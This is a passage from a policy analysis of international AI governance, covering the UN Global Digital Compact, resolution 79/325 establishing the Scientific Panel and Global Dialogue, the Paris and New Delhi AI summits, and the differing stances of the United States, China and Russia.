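The Republic of the Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, responded with a motion not to vote on the amendment. Mexico supported the motion, which passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The seven against were Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Mwangi and colleagues describe this as a vote on the amendment itself, but the UN, ABC News and TASS all describe a decision not to consider it. A government could therefore have found Russia's wording acceptable and still voted for the motion because it opposed reopening the text on the day of the summit.

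The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). Russia distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact. Guterres nevertheless called the result the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI. It was universal in that every state could take part, but not every state supported it.

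The African Group's intervention is better evidence for the UN's defenders. Of its 54 members, 48 were on the Advisory Body's list of 118, and the group acted together to save the text. AI was surely not its main reason, as the Pact also dealt with debt, development finance and African seats on the Security Council. But some members did speak about AI at the summit, among them Malawi and the Comoros, which had not been at Bletchley. Malawi favoured a global framework on the safe use of AI, and the Comoros called for partnerships to share its benefits.

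### What the Compact commits states to

The section on AI in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* starts from the principle that all countries, especially developing ones, should have "full and equal representation" in governing AI. Its four aims are to assess where AI is heading, make national approaches to governance compatible, help countries build their own capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight.

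States "commit" to only two new steps, setting up the Scientific Panel and starting the Global Dialogue, and chose weaker verbs for the rest. They "call on" the organisations that write technical standards to work together so that AI systems are safe, reliable and respectful of human rights. On capacity-building, meaning help for countries to train people and obtain computing power, data and models, they "encourage" international partnerships and say they will use existing programmes. They "emphasize" the importance of investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists.

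On public funding, states asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took into account the Advisory Body's recommendation of a Global Fund, and to submit them to the Assembly by September 2025. Negotiators had removed the fund from the draft in July, and the Advisory Body's final report, published in September, may be why it was mentioned again. The request did not create a fund, and no government has to contribute because the financing would be voluntary.

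The table compares the seven recommendations with what states agreed to in the Compact and in the 2025 resolution that followed it.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What states adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly, quarterly and ad hoc reports | Panel with one yearly report and optional thematic briefs | Weakened |
| Dialogue twice a year, including reports of AI incidents | Dialogue once a year, with no provision for reporting incidents | Weakened |
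| AI standards exchange | Appeal to standards organisations to cooperate | Dropped |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships and existing UN programmes | Dropped |
| Global fund for AI | Request for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
| Global framework for AI training data | Working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a proposal for an office on all digital technology | Weakened |

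States kept the proposals for discussion and assessing evidence, and cut back those that cost money or would have given the UN a continuing role in standards. This was a bad bargain for many poorer countries, because the proposals on funding and computing power would have helped them most directly.

### Resolution 79/325

The Compact left open how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations to settle this, according to a post on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote as resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

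**Selection of the Panel.** The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. This gives the Secretary-General most of the influence over the selection, although he must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. UN employees are not eligible. The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

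No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can hold at most four seats between them. This limit keeps either country or a single company from dominating the Panel, but it also excludes some of the people who know frontier models best. The Assembly voted to appoint the first members in February 2026.

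Under paragraph 1, the Panel provides "evidence-based scientific assessments" that draw together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does not carry out its own experiments. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report that safeguards on advanced models often fail and estimate how much harm might follow, but it could not recommend that governments ban such models.

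The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), one of the Advisory Body's precedents, works under a similar rule. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Resolution 79/325 gives them no such power over the AI Panel's report, though they can comment when the co-chairs brief the Assembly. The Panel may therefore have gained more freedom in how it describes the evidence by giving up recommendations.

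The preamble limits the resolution to non-military AI, and this restriction became broader during the negotiations. The second revision of the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), merely described the Compact as dealing with "the non-military domain". The third revision, dated 24 June, applied the restriction to the resolution as well. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the adopted text kept that wording.

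The Panel therefore cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in planning attacks. The Advisory Body had listed autonomous weapons among its concerns, though it too wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses. General-purpose models are hard to classify as civilian or military, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. On a natural reading, the Panel may still study whether a civilian model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but a government that disliked such a study could argue that it falls outside the Panel's remit.

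The Dialogue takes place every year for up to two days, alongside other UN meetings, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly gave it seven themes: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; gaps in capacity; the social and economic effects of AI; compatibility between national approaches; human rights; transparency and oversight; and open-source models. These themes share the two days with speeches by ministers and the Panel's presentation, so none can get much time.

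Paragraph 8 of the resolution could turn out to be the most important. It instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Unlike the co-chairs' summaries, these understandings require agreement. They will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, but the resolution does not say that they will lead to rules.

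The Secretary-General has to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", so they get no new budget. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that an early draft asked for a dedicated secretariat drawing on the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The final text asks only for "appropriate Secretariat support".

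The Assembly may also decide at the 2027–28 review whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The first Panel members serve until February 2029, so they could learn during their terms that the Panel will end or change greatly.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports reactions to the resolution that differed in emphasis. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the resolution sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. The EU had cared most about the Panel's independence and the participation of groups outside government. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the bloc's flexibility did not mean it had given up its core priorities, above all capacity-building. Developing countries had won seats in the forum, but the resolution contains no new money for them.

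### Is the UN too slow and unskilled for AI?

Sceptics say the UN moves too slowly to govern AI and lacks the technical skill to do so. The timetable supports the complaint about speed. Three years passed between *Our Common Agenda* and the Summit of the Future. States then took 11 months to agree on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly took nearly six more to appoint the Panel. AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

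Defenders reply that the institutions can be quicker than the negotiations that created them. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Panel "considerably agile" because it reports every year. But a year is a long time in AI, and the first draft of the Compact provided for reports twice as often, with early warnings in between. The Advisory Body also wanted ad hoc reports on new risks. States removed the features that would have best answered the objection. The Panel still has some room to react quickly, since it can write thematic briefs when it considers them necessary and update the Assembly twice a year.

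The UN's slowness matters less for some tasks than for others. A government that wants to test a model before its release has weeks or months, so the UN is badly placed to help. But building a shared understanding of the evidence among 193 states takes years in any case, and a quick meeting of 28 governments does not shorten that work for the other 165. The Advisory Body accepted this kind of division, writing that the UN should lead in some areas, help to coordinate in others and sometimes "step aside".

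Defenders point out that the UN can draw on outside experts for the technical skill it lacks. Panel members come from universities, companies, civil society and governments, and they may consult other experts informally. The IPCC has worked similarly for decades, assessing research that scientists elsewhere carry out. The panel's work would be most useful to governments with few AI experts, which otherwise have to rely on companies or foreign institutes for information. Speaking for the EU, Denmark argued that developing countries stand to gain most from shared knowledge.

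The comparison with climate science is imperfect because climate researchers publish most of their data, while much of the best evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that build them. Under the Compact, the Panel is to draw on existing research networks and initiatives, so it can use whatever the safety institutes and companies publish, but resolution 79/325 does not oblige companies to share anything with it.

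## The case for putting access and economic benefit first, as at Paris and New Delhi

The hosts of the Paris and New Delhi summits saw most countries' first problem with AI as a lack of access to data centres, engineers and models that work in their languages. A seat at the UN does not provide these. The hosts wanted summits to bring together the governments, companies and foundations that could supply computing power, training and money.

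Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit and made the case in his speech there, published on his office's website, PMIndia. "Governance is not just about managing risks and rivalries," he said. In his view, it also means promoting innovation and giving everyone access to AI, especially in the Global South (broadly, developing countries), where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. He expected AI to improve millions of lives through better health care, education and farming. He urged countries to pool resources and build open-source systems, which anyone can use and adapt.

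Data is on Modi's list because a model learns from what people have already written, drawn and recorded. He pointed out that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would probably draw a right-hander, because right-handers dominate the training data. The problem is more serious for speakers of less common languages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up, but AI barely works in the farmer's language. Companies have little commercial reason to collect data for small groups of poor customers, so the argument for public or charitable money is strongest here.

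The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was more concerned with catching up. Closing the first day in Paris, he said France and Europe wanted to speed up and narrow the gap with their competitors (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He asked for simpler European rules and urged European companies to buy European AI.

"Access" therefore had two meanings at these summits. For France it mostly meant having its own AI industry, while many developing countries would be satisfied with affordable AI that meets their needs. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that most countries cannot realistically build every layer of the technology themselves, from chips to models. It recommends that they focus on particular national needs and cites the example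 of India, which is adding AI to its existing digital public services and working across 22 languages.

Supporters of the access view also argue against concentrating summits on severe risks. A government with no frontier developers can contribute little to a discussion about restraining them, but it can do a lot to bring AI into its clinics and schools. Going without a useful technology also harms people, even though there is no accident to report. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris summit that "the biggest risk is missing out", though Google stands to profit if countries adopt AI quickly.

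### Paris, 10–11 February 2025

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to the Paris summit, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley. France's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, counted more than 800 participants in the groups that helped to prepare the summit, which met regularly from the summer of 2024. The ministry also boasted that France was one of only seven countries taking part in all the landmark international AI initiatives. This is apparently the same count that the UN's Advisory Body had used to show how few countries had a say.

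The summit had five workstreams, whose aims the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*:

- public-interest AI: building open infrastructure for social, economic and environmental benefit
- the future of work: encouraging uses of AI that improve productivity and well-being
- innovation and culture: helping AI businesses work with the rest of the economy, especially the creative industries
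- trust in AI: strengthening trust on the basis of a scientific consensus about safety and security
- global AI governance: making it more effective

The workstream on public-interest AI is closest to the argument for access. According to Campus France, an agency that promotes French higher education, the organisers wanted cheaper models, good data that respects individual freedoms, wider access to computing power, and training for future talent around the world. The severe risks that were the main subject at Bletchley came under one of the five workstreams.

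The closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, covers a similar range. In it, governments list six priorities: making AI more accessible; keeping it safe, open and ethical; helping innovation thrive without letting a few companies dominate the market; improving working life; making AI sustainable for people and the planet; and coordinating international governance better (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The passage on market concentration is the most likely to worry the largest AI companies, because it presents their dominance as a problem in itself.

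Of the 58 countries that signed the Paris declaration, 27 were the EU's member states and seven were African. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also lists the African Union Commission among the signatories. According to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed, although the French presidency said more countries might still join.

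### What became of the Paris launches

On the summit's second day, a group of funders launched Current AI, a partnership to develop AI in the public interest. It started with $400 million in commitments from the French government, Google, Salesforce and foundations including Ford and MacArthur, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Current AI planned to open up datasets in fields such as health and education, pay for open-source tools and develop ways to audit AI systems. Its nine partner countries included Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. France contributed €100 million, according to Stanciuc.

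Seventeen months later, in July 2026, commitments still stood at just over $400 million and Current AI had only just started spending, Stanciuc reports. Those commitments are about a sixth of the $2.5 billion it hopes to raise over five years. A new organisation needs time to hire people and choose projects. Its backers also expect no financial return, so it can work on things that no company would pay for. But the $400 million announced in Paris consisted of pledges, and little of it can have reached anyone by the summer of 2026.

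One of its early products is the Gap Map, an index of open-source AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a first version covering 421 tools, models, datasets and hardware projects from 228 organisations, with another 24,400 items still to sort. The map could help funders see what is missing, but it does not provide models or computing power.

France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (France's Ministry for Ecological Transition, 2025) lists 91 partners at the start, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. They joined for dialogue and joint projects, which are harder for outsiders to check than spending. A year later, governments made energy efficiency one of the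 seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration, but the text mentions neither the coalition nor Current AI. The summit series has no secretariat to follow up on such launches, and each new host has more reason to announce its own projects than to report on its predecessor's.

By far the largest sum France announced was €109 billion of private investment in the country. The United Arab Emirates was expected to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion for a huge data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion. Together they would make up roughly half of the total or more. Macron said the money would come over "the years to come", so the figure represents planned rather than actual spending.

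It is also unclear how much of this investment the summit caused. Macron said investors were confirming the €109 billion at the summit, which suggests they had decided on some of it earlier. He also gave investors reasons to choose France that had little to do with the summit, saying that nuclear power produced more than 75% of French electricity, that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, and that his government had identified 35 available sites for data centres.

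The Paris summit promoted public-interest AI for the world, but the investment promised to France was more than 250 times as large as the commitments to Current AI. France already had much better access to AI than most countries. Macron told his audience to "choose Europe and France for AI" and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first host from the Global South, and it opened the summit to the public. About 300,000 people came, according to Brookings. Brookings staff who took part found the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, told the staff that the openness was deliberate and gave more people access to leading thinkers on AI.

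In his opening speech, Modi said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, but India believes AI will benefit the world only if people share it. PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also reports that he was pleased that three Indian companies had launched AI models and apps at the summit. Like Macron, he was promoting his own country's industry, and he invited the world to "Design and Develop in India". He also called for labels on AI-generated content, like nutrition labels on food, and for AI that is safe for children, but neither proposal is in the Declaration.

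The Declaration has seven pillars, each with at least one voluntary initiative. The table is based on the full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Pillar | Attached initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote access to basic AI resources and local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Spread successful uses of AI between regions |
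| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Share tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | Share practices that help more people use AI |
| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Prepare workers for an economy that uses AI |
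| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | Make AI systems more resilient and energy-efficient |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Declaration. Governments "take note" of most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without endorsing it. They set no deadlines and promise no money.

This is a weak result even if access should come first. In Paris, Modi had said that the Global South lacked computing power, talent, data and financial resources. The Declaration addresses talent with principles and a playbook for training workers. It provides no computing power itself, only the charter's broad aim of promoting "access to foundational AI resources", without specifying who would supply or pay for them. It contains no plan for sharing data or raising money. Some of the initiatives could still be useful, because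 a health ministry with few AI experts can save time and money by copying a project that worked elsewhere.

In the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading foreign AI developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam promised to share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of their models across languages and cultures, which would help show whether a model works for people like the farmer in Stanciuc's example. Both promises are voluntary, and neither deals with severe risks.

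India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the investment pledged around the summit at more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion in venture capital. As in Paris, these were plans for future spending, mostly in the host country.

The United States offered another form of access. Brookings describes how American officials promoted a programme to export chips, cloud services and models that partner countries could use to build their own "sovereign" AI while keeping sensitive data at home. A country that can afford American technology can probably get AI faster by buying it than by waiting for an international fund. But the buyer would depend on American suppliers, which weakens the claim that its AI is sovereign.

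### Why the counts of endorsers differ

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers range from 86 to 92. Some governments signed late, and two endorsers are not countries: the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poorer countries.

As of 21 February 2026, 86 countries and these two organisations had endorsed the declaration. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), from India's state broadcaster, correctly reported 88 countries and international organisations. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) included the organisations in its text, but its headline wrongly gave the total as 88 countries.

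Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, raising the total to 91 countries and organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU but left out IFAD. India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, so one more country has apparently joined since.

All 27 EU member states are on that list, but only 12 of Africa's 54 states. That is more than the three African signatories at Bletchley and the seven in Paris, but still a small share for a summit that was presented as representing the Global South. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list. The list does include both Iran and Israel, and both Russia and Ukraine. It is remarkable that these governments endorsed the same text, although agreement was easier because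 the text required so little of them.

### Did severe risks lose their forum?

Some AI company leaders and safety researchers were unhappy with the new agenda. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, had similar concerns. Their complaint is most serious if Velasco and colleagues are right that no other forum focused on the most capable AI systems.

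Experts still discussed severe risks at the summits, but the risks no longer had the same place in what governments agreed. According to Brookings, the OECD introduced a reporting framework in Paris through which AI developers disclose how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and a panel in New Delhi discussed a second version. Also in New Delhi, Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, and civil society groups discussed how to test AI, including the problem that new models outgrow the existing tests.

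Defenders of the New Delhi Declaration point out that trust and security remained in the text. Governments called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". But unlike at the first two summits, they did not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies "that enable innovation".

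The wording reflects the view that safety matters because people will not use AI they do not trust. This view gives companies and governments more reason to prevent failures that users notice, such as a wrong diagnosis, than to stop a model from helping a terrorist make a weapon, because most of the weapon's victims would never have used the model.

Access and safety conflict most directly over open-source AI. Modi argued that open code would let millions of young people make AI better and safer, which is plausible for most software. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, it cannot take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for the model. This matters mainly for the most capable models, and many useful applications, such as identifying plant diseases, probably do not need one. In the Declaration, governments supported open-source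 applications "where appropriate" but did not specify when that is.

Supporters of the access agenda also argue that broad support needs a broad agenda. The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* describes the voluntary approach as an effort to reconcile the priorities of advanced AI economies with those of developing countries that want the technology. The Bletchley summit is a partial counterexample, because China, the United States and several developing countries signed a declaration centred on severe risks. But Britain had chosen whom to invite, and its declaration, like New Delhi's, required little of the signatories.

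A New Delhi text with firm duties to test frontier models would probably have lost some signatories, but so would one that obliged rich countries to pay for computing power in poor ones. The Declaration is therefore weak only partly because its agenda was broad, and partly because governments would not accept demanding obligations on either subject.

By 2026 the summit series had come to resemble the Track 2 that Velasco and colleagues had proposed, but governments had not created the smaller Track 1 on advanced AI meant to accompany it.

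## The positions of the United States, China and Russia

A smaller track on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. The two governments disagree about where countries should discuss AI and whether international bodies should help to govern it. The American government prefers national rules and bilateral agreements, while the Chinese government wants the UN to play the central role. Russia has no company building models at the frontier, but it has begun to sponsor UN texts on AI and wants governments to control the process.

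### The American case against global governance

Under President Joe Biden, the United States supported some international efforts on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in March 2024 it sponsored the first of the two AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted by consensus that year. Its policy changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

Vice President J.D. Vance announced the change in Paris three weeks later. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules for burdening American technology companies. He also suggested that big companies sometimes ask for safety rules because they would protect those companies from competitors.

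Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit that AI governance must be local because it has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said the Trump administration wanted a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property, and that it preferred rules for particular uses and industries to general ones.

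He also argued that officials who centralise power in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". And he thought that a focus on speculative risks hurts developing countries, because it protects established companies and keeps those countries out of the AI economy.

The argument for local rules is convincing for how people use AI. A government in Nairobi is better placed than a UN committee to decide how Kenyan schools should use a chatbot. But Kratsios also said that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Their governments can regulate schools and hospitals, but have little influence over how an American company trains a model or tests it before release. If all governance is local, those decisions stay with the company and the American government.

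So far, the UN has set up a panel that is not allowed to recommend policies and a yearly discussion without negotiations. Neither is a powerful regulator, so the American objection to central control makes most sense as a worry about what these bodies could lead to. That worry has some basis, since the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue are supposed to agree on "common understandings" with governments, though agreeing on these would still fall far short of creating a regulator.

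Kratsios warned that AI's potential could go unrealised for decades, as he said nuclear power's had. However, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power. Kratsios named lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, and a serious AI accident would damage trust far more than a meeting in Geneva could.

### What the United States offers instead

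The American alternative is for each country to build "sovereign" AI from the best parts available, which Kratsios said are American. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and announced several kinds of help for buyers:

- a National Champions Initiative to fit partner countries' own companies into the American system
- new AI programmes at American agencies that finance exports and development, along with a new World Bank fund
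- a Tech Prosperity Corps, run through the Peace Corps, to send technical volunteers to importing countries
- an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own

For a government that mainly wants access to AI, this programme is more concrete than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, because it specifies who will provide the money and the staff. But the money helps countries import American technology, so the programme also serves American exporters.

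Kratsios said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours." But the buyer would still need replacement chips and updated models, and the American government can restrict their export. Kratsios himself described such a restriction when he said that Trump had repealed a Biden-era rule placing partner countries such as India in a "supposed second tier" for AI exports. A later president could bring back such a rule without India's consent.

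### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

Vance's speech is the closest thing to a public explanation of the American refusal to sign in Paris. The title of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI was already a problem because the administration disliked both words. In New Delhi, Kratsios described "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" such as "climate or equity" as excuses for bureaucracy. The Paris signatories also called for better coordination of international governance and warned against market concentration, which mostly involves American companies.

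The British government gave different reasons. A spokesperson said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The Trump administration, by contrast, objected to global governance itself. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, and Britain joined other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

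The British explanation is plausible. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no reference to biological weapons or cyber attacks. If vagueness about security was enough reason to refuse in Paris, it should have been enough in New Delhi too. Britain also had reasons, such as trade and defence, to avoid a public split with the new American administration, and these may have influenced its decision in Paris.

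### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

The Trump administration had few reasons to refuse the New Delhi text, which required nothing of it. The main theme, the spread of AI to more countries, also suited its effort to sell AI abroad. Refusing would have embarrassed India, an important partner, for little gain.

Still, the signature is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's speech. He had told other governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The Declaration does not require any country to give up self-determination, so by his own standard it was probably symbolic. Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, although he doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic".

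He was much harsher about the UN's Global Dialogue, which he accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". Its first full session was still five months away, and the General Assembly had held only an opening debate, in September 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, delegates at that debate discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI, and many praised its potential. This account does not seem to support his accusation.

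The US administration probably treats the two sets of meetings differently largely because it has more control at the AI summits. There, a government can shape the host's draft and decline to join if it dislikes the result, while at the General Assembly other countries can outvote it.

### The vote on the UN Scientific Panel

On 12 February 2026, a week before the New Delhi summit, the UN General Assembly considered the appointment of the 40 experts whom Guterres had recommended for the Scientific Panel. It could have appointed them without a vote, but the American representative asked for a recorded one. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026).

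The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The charge of overreach is legally weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly initiate studies to promote international cooperation in political, economic and social matters, and the Panel assesses studies and cannot regulate anything. The argument about priorities is more reasonable when the UN is short of money, but governments had already ruled out new funding for both bodies.

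The United States had not asked for a vote in August 2025, when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue through resolution 79/325. It was willing to vote alone at that meeting, where, according to the United Nations, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

The United States opposed global AI governance more openly over the following months. At the Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said the country totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States then voted against a resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. American delegates said the text risked being a first step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North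 Korea and Russia also voted no.

Few governments voted with the United States in February. American allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did China and Russia, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. But 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, so the result is stronger evidence of American isolation than of how much other governments cared about the appointments.

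Some of the Panel's supporters also had concerns. Britain's representative said the Panel would need to be trusted as independent, and asked its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies him as a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine's representative said he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. These criticisms are more useful than the American one because the Panel can respond to them.

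The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so its objection did not stop the appointments. But most of the companies with the best evidence about frontier AI are American and have no duty to share it with the Panel. If the administration discouraged them from cooperating, that would harm the Panel much more than the US vote did.

### China's case for the UN

Xi Jinping presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its main principle is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China also supported talks on creating an international AI institution within the UN. In July 2024 it sponsored the second of that year's consensus resolutions, on helping countries build their AI capacity.

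China kept to this theme after the February vote, when its representative asked the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China did not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework.

China's access to the AI summits depends on the host. Britain and South Korea invited China to their summits but excluded it from the smaller sessions. At the UN General Assembly, nobody can exclude China from the main meeting.

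China also has more practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a majority there and often negotiate with China as a bloc. A UN programme that helped them acquire AI could create customers for Chinese companies, much as the American export programme does for American ones. China has also complained for years about American limits on chip exports, and a UN text in favour of sharing technology would support its complaint.

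Supporting the UN has so far required little of China. The Scientific Panel cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. China's willingness to accept oversight would be clearer if it let outsiders test its most capable models before release. Its emphasis on capacity-building does not show whether it would allow such tests.

China has meanwhile founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it in July 2026, the same month as the first Global Dialogue. Under the original proposal, the organisation would help countries, especially developing ones, gain access to AI, and would coordinate rules and technical standards. China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters.

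Chinese officials say the organisation will support the UN's work, but a separate body in Shanghai is an odd choice for a government that wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The organisation's tasks overlap with those of the UN's Global Dialogue, which covers capacity gaps and the compatibility of national rules. As founder and host, China can expect more influence there than it has as one of 193 UN members. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have both set up their own ways to supply AI to poorer countries, despite their very different views of the UN.

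### Russia's resolution

The Assembly refused to consider Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future in 2024, but in late November 2026 its Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The committee deals with economic and financial questions and includes all member states.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, counted 42, but the difference would not change the result.

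In the draft, states would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss the non-military use of AI for development, and express support for the Panel and the Dialogue. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, adds that they would stress technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity and "digital sovereignty". The aim was for governments to review the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue.

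Many of the governments that voted against the draft had welcomed the Panel in February, and their objections were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure, and Britain said the vote proved that there was no consensus.

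The procedure matters because companies and civil society take part in the Dialogue, and its co-chairs write the summary. A resolution in which governments alone judge the first year would shift influence away from non-governmental participants, as Russia had wanted in 2024. According to РАПСИ, other delegations had accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiation and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary. Chumakov said Russia had removed the most contentious passages and denied that the draft duplicated existing work.

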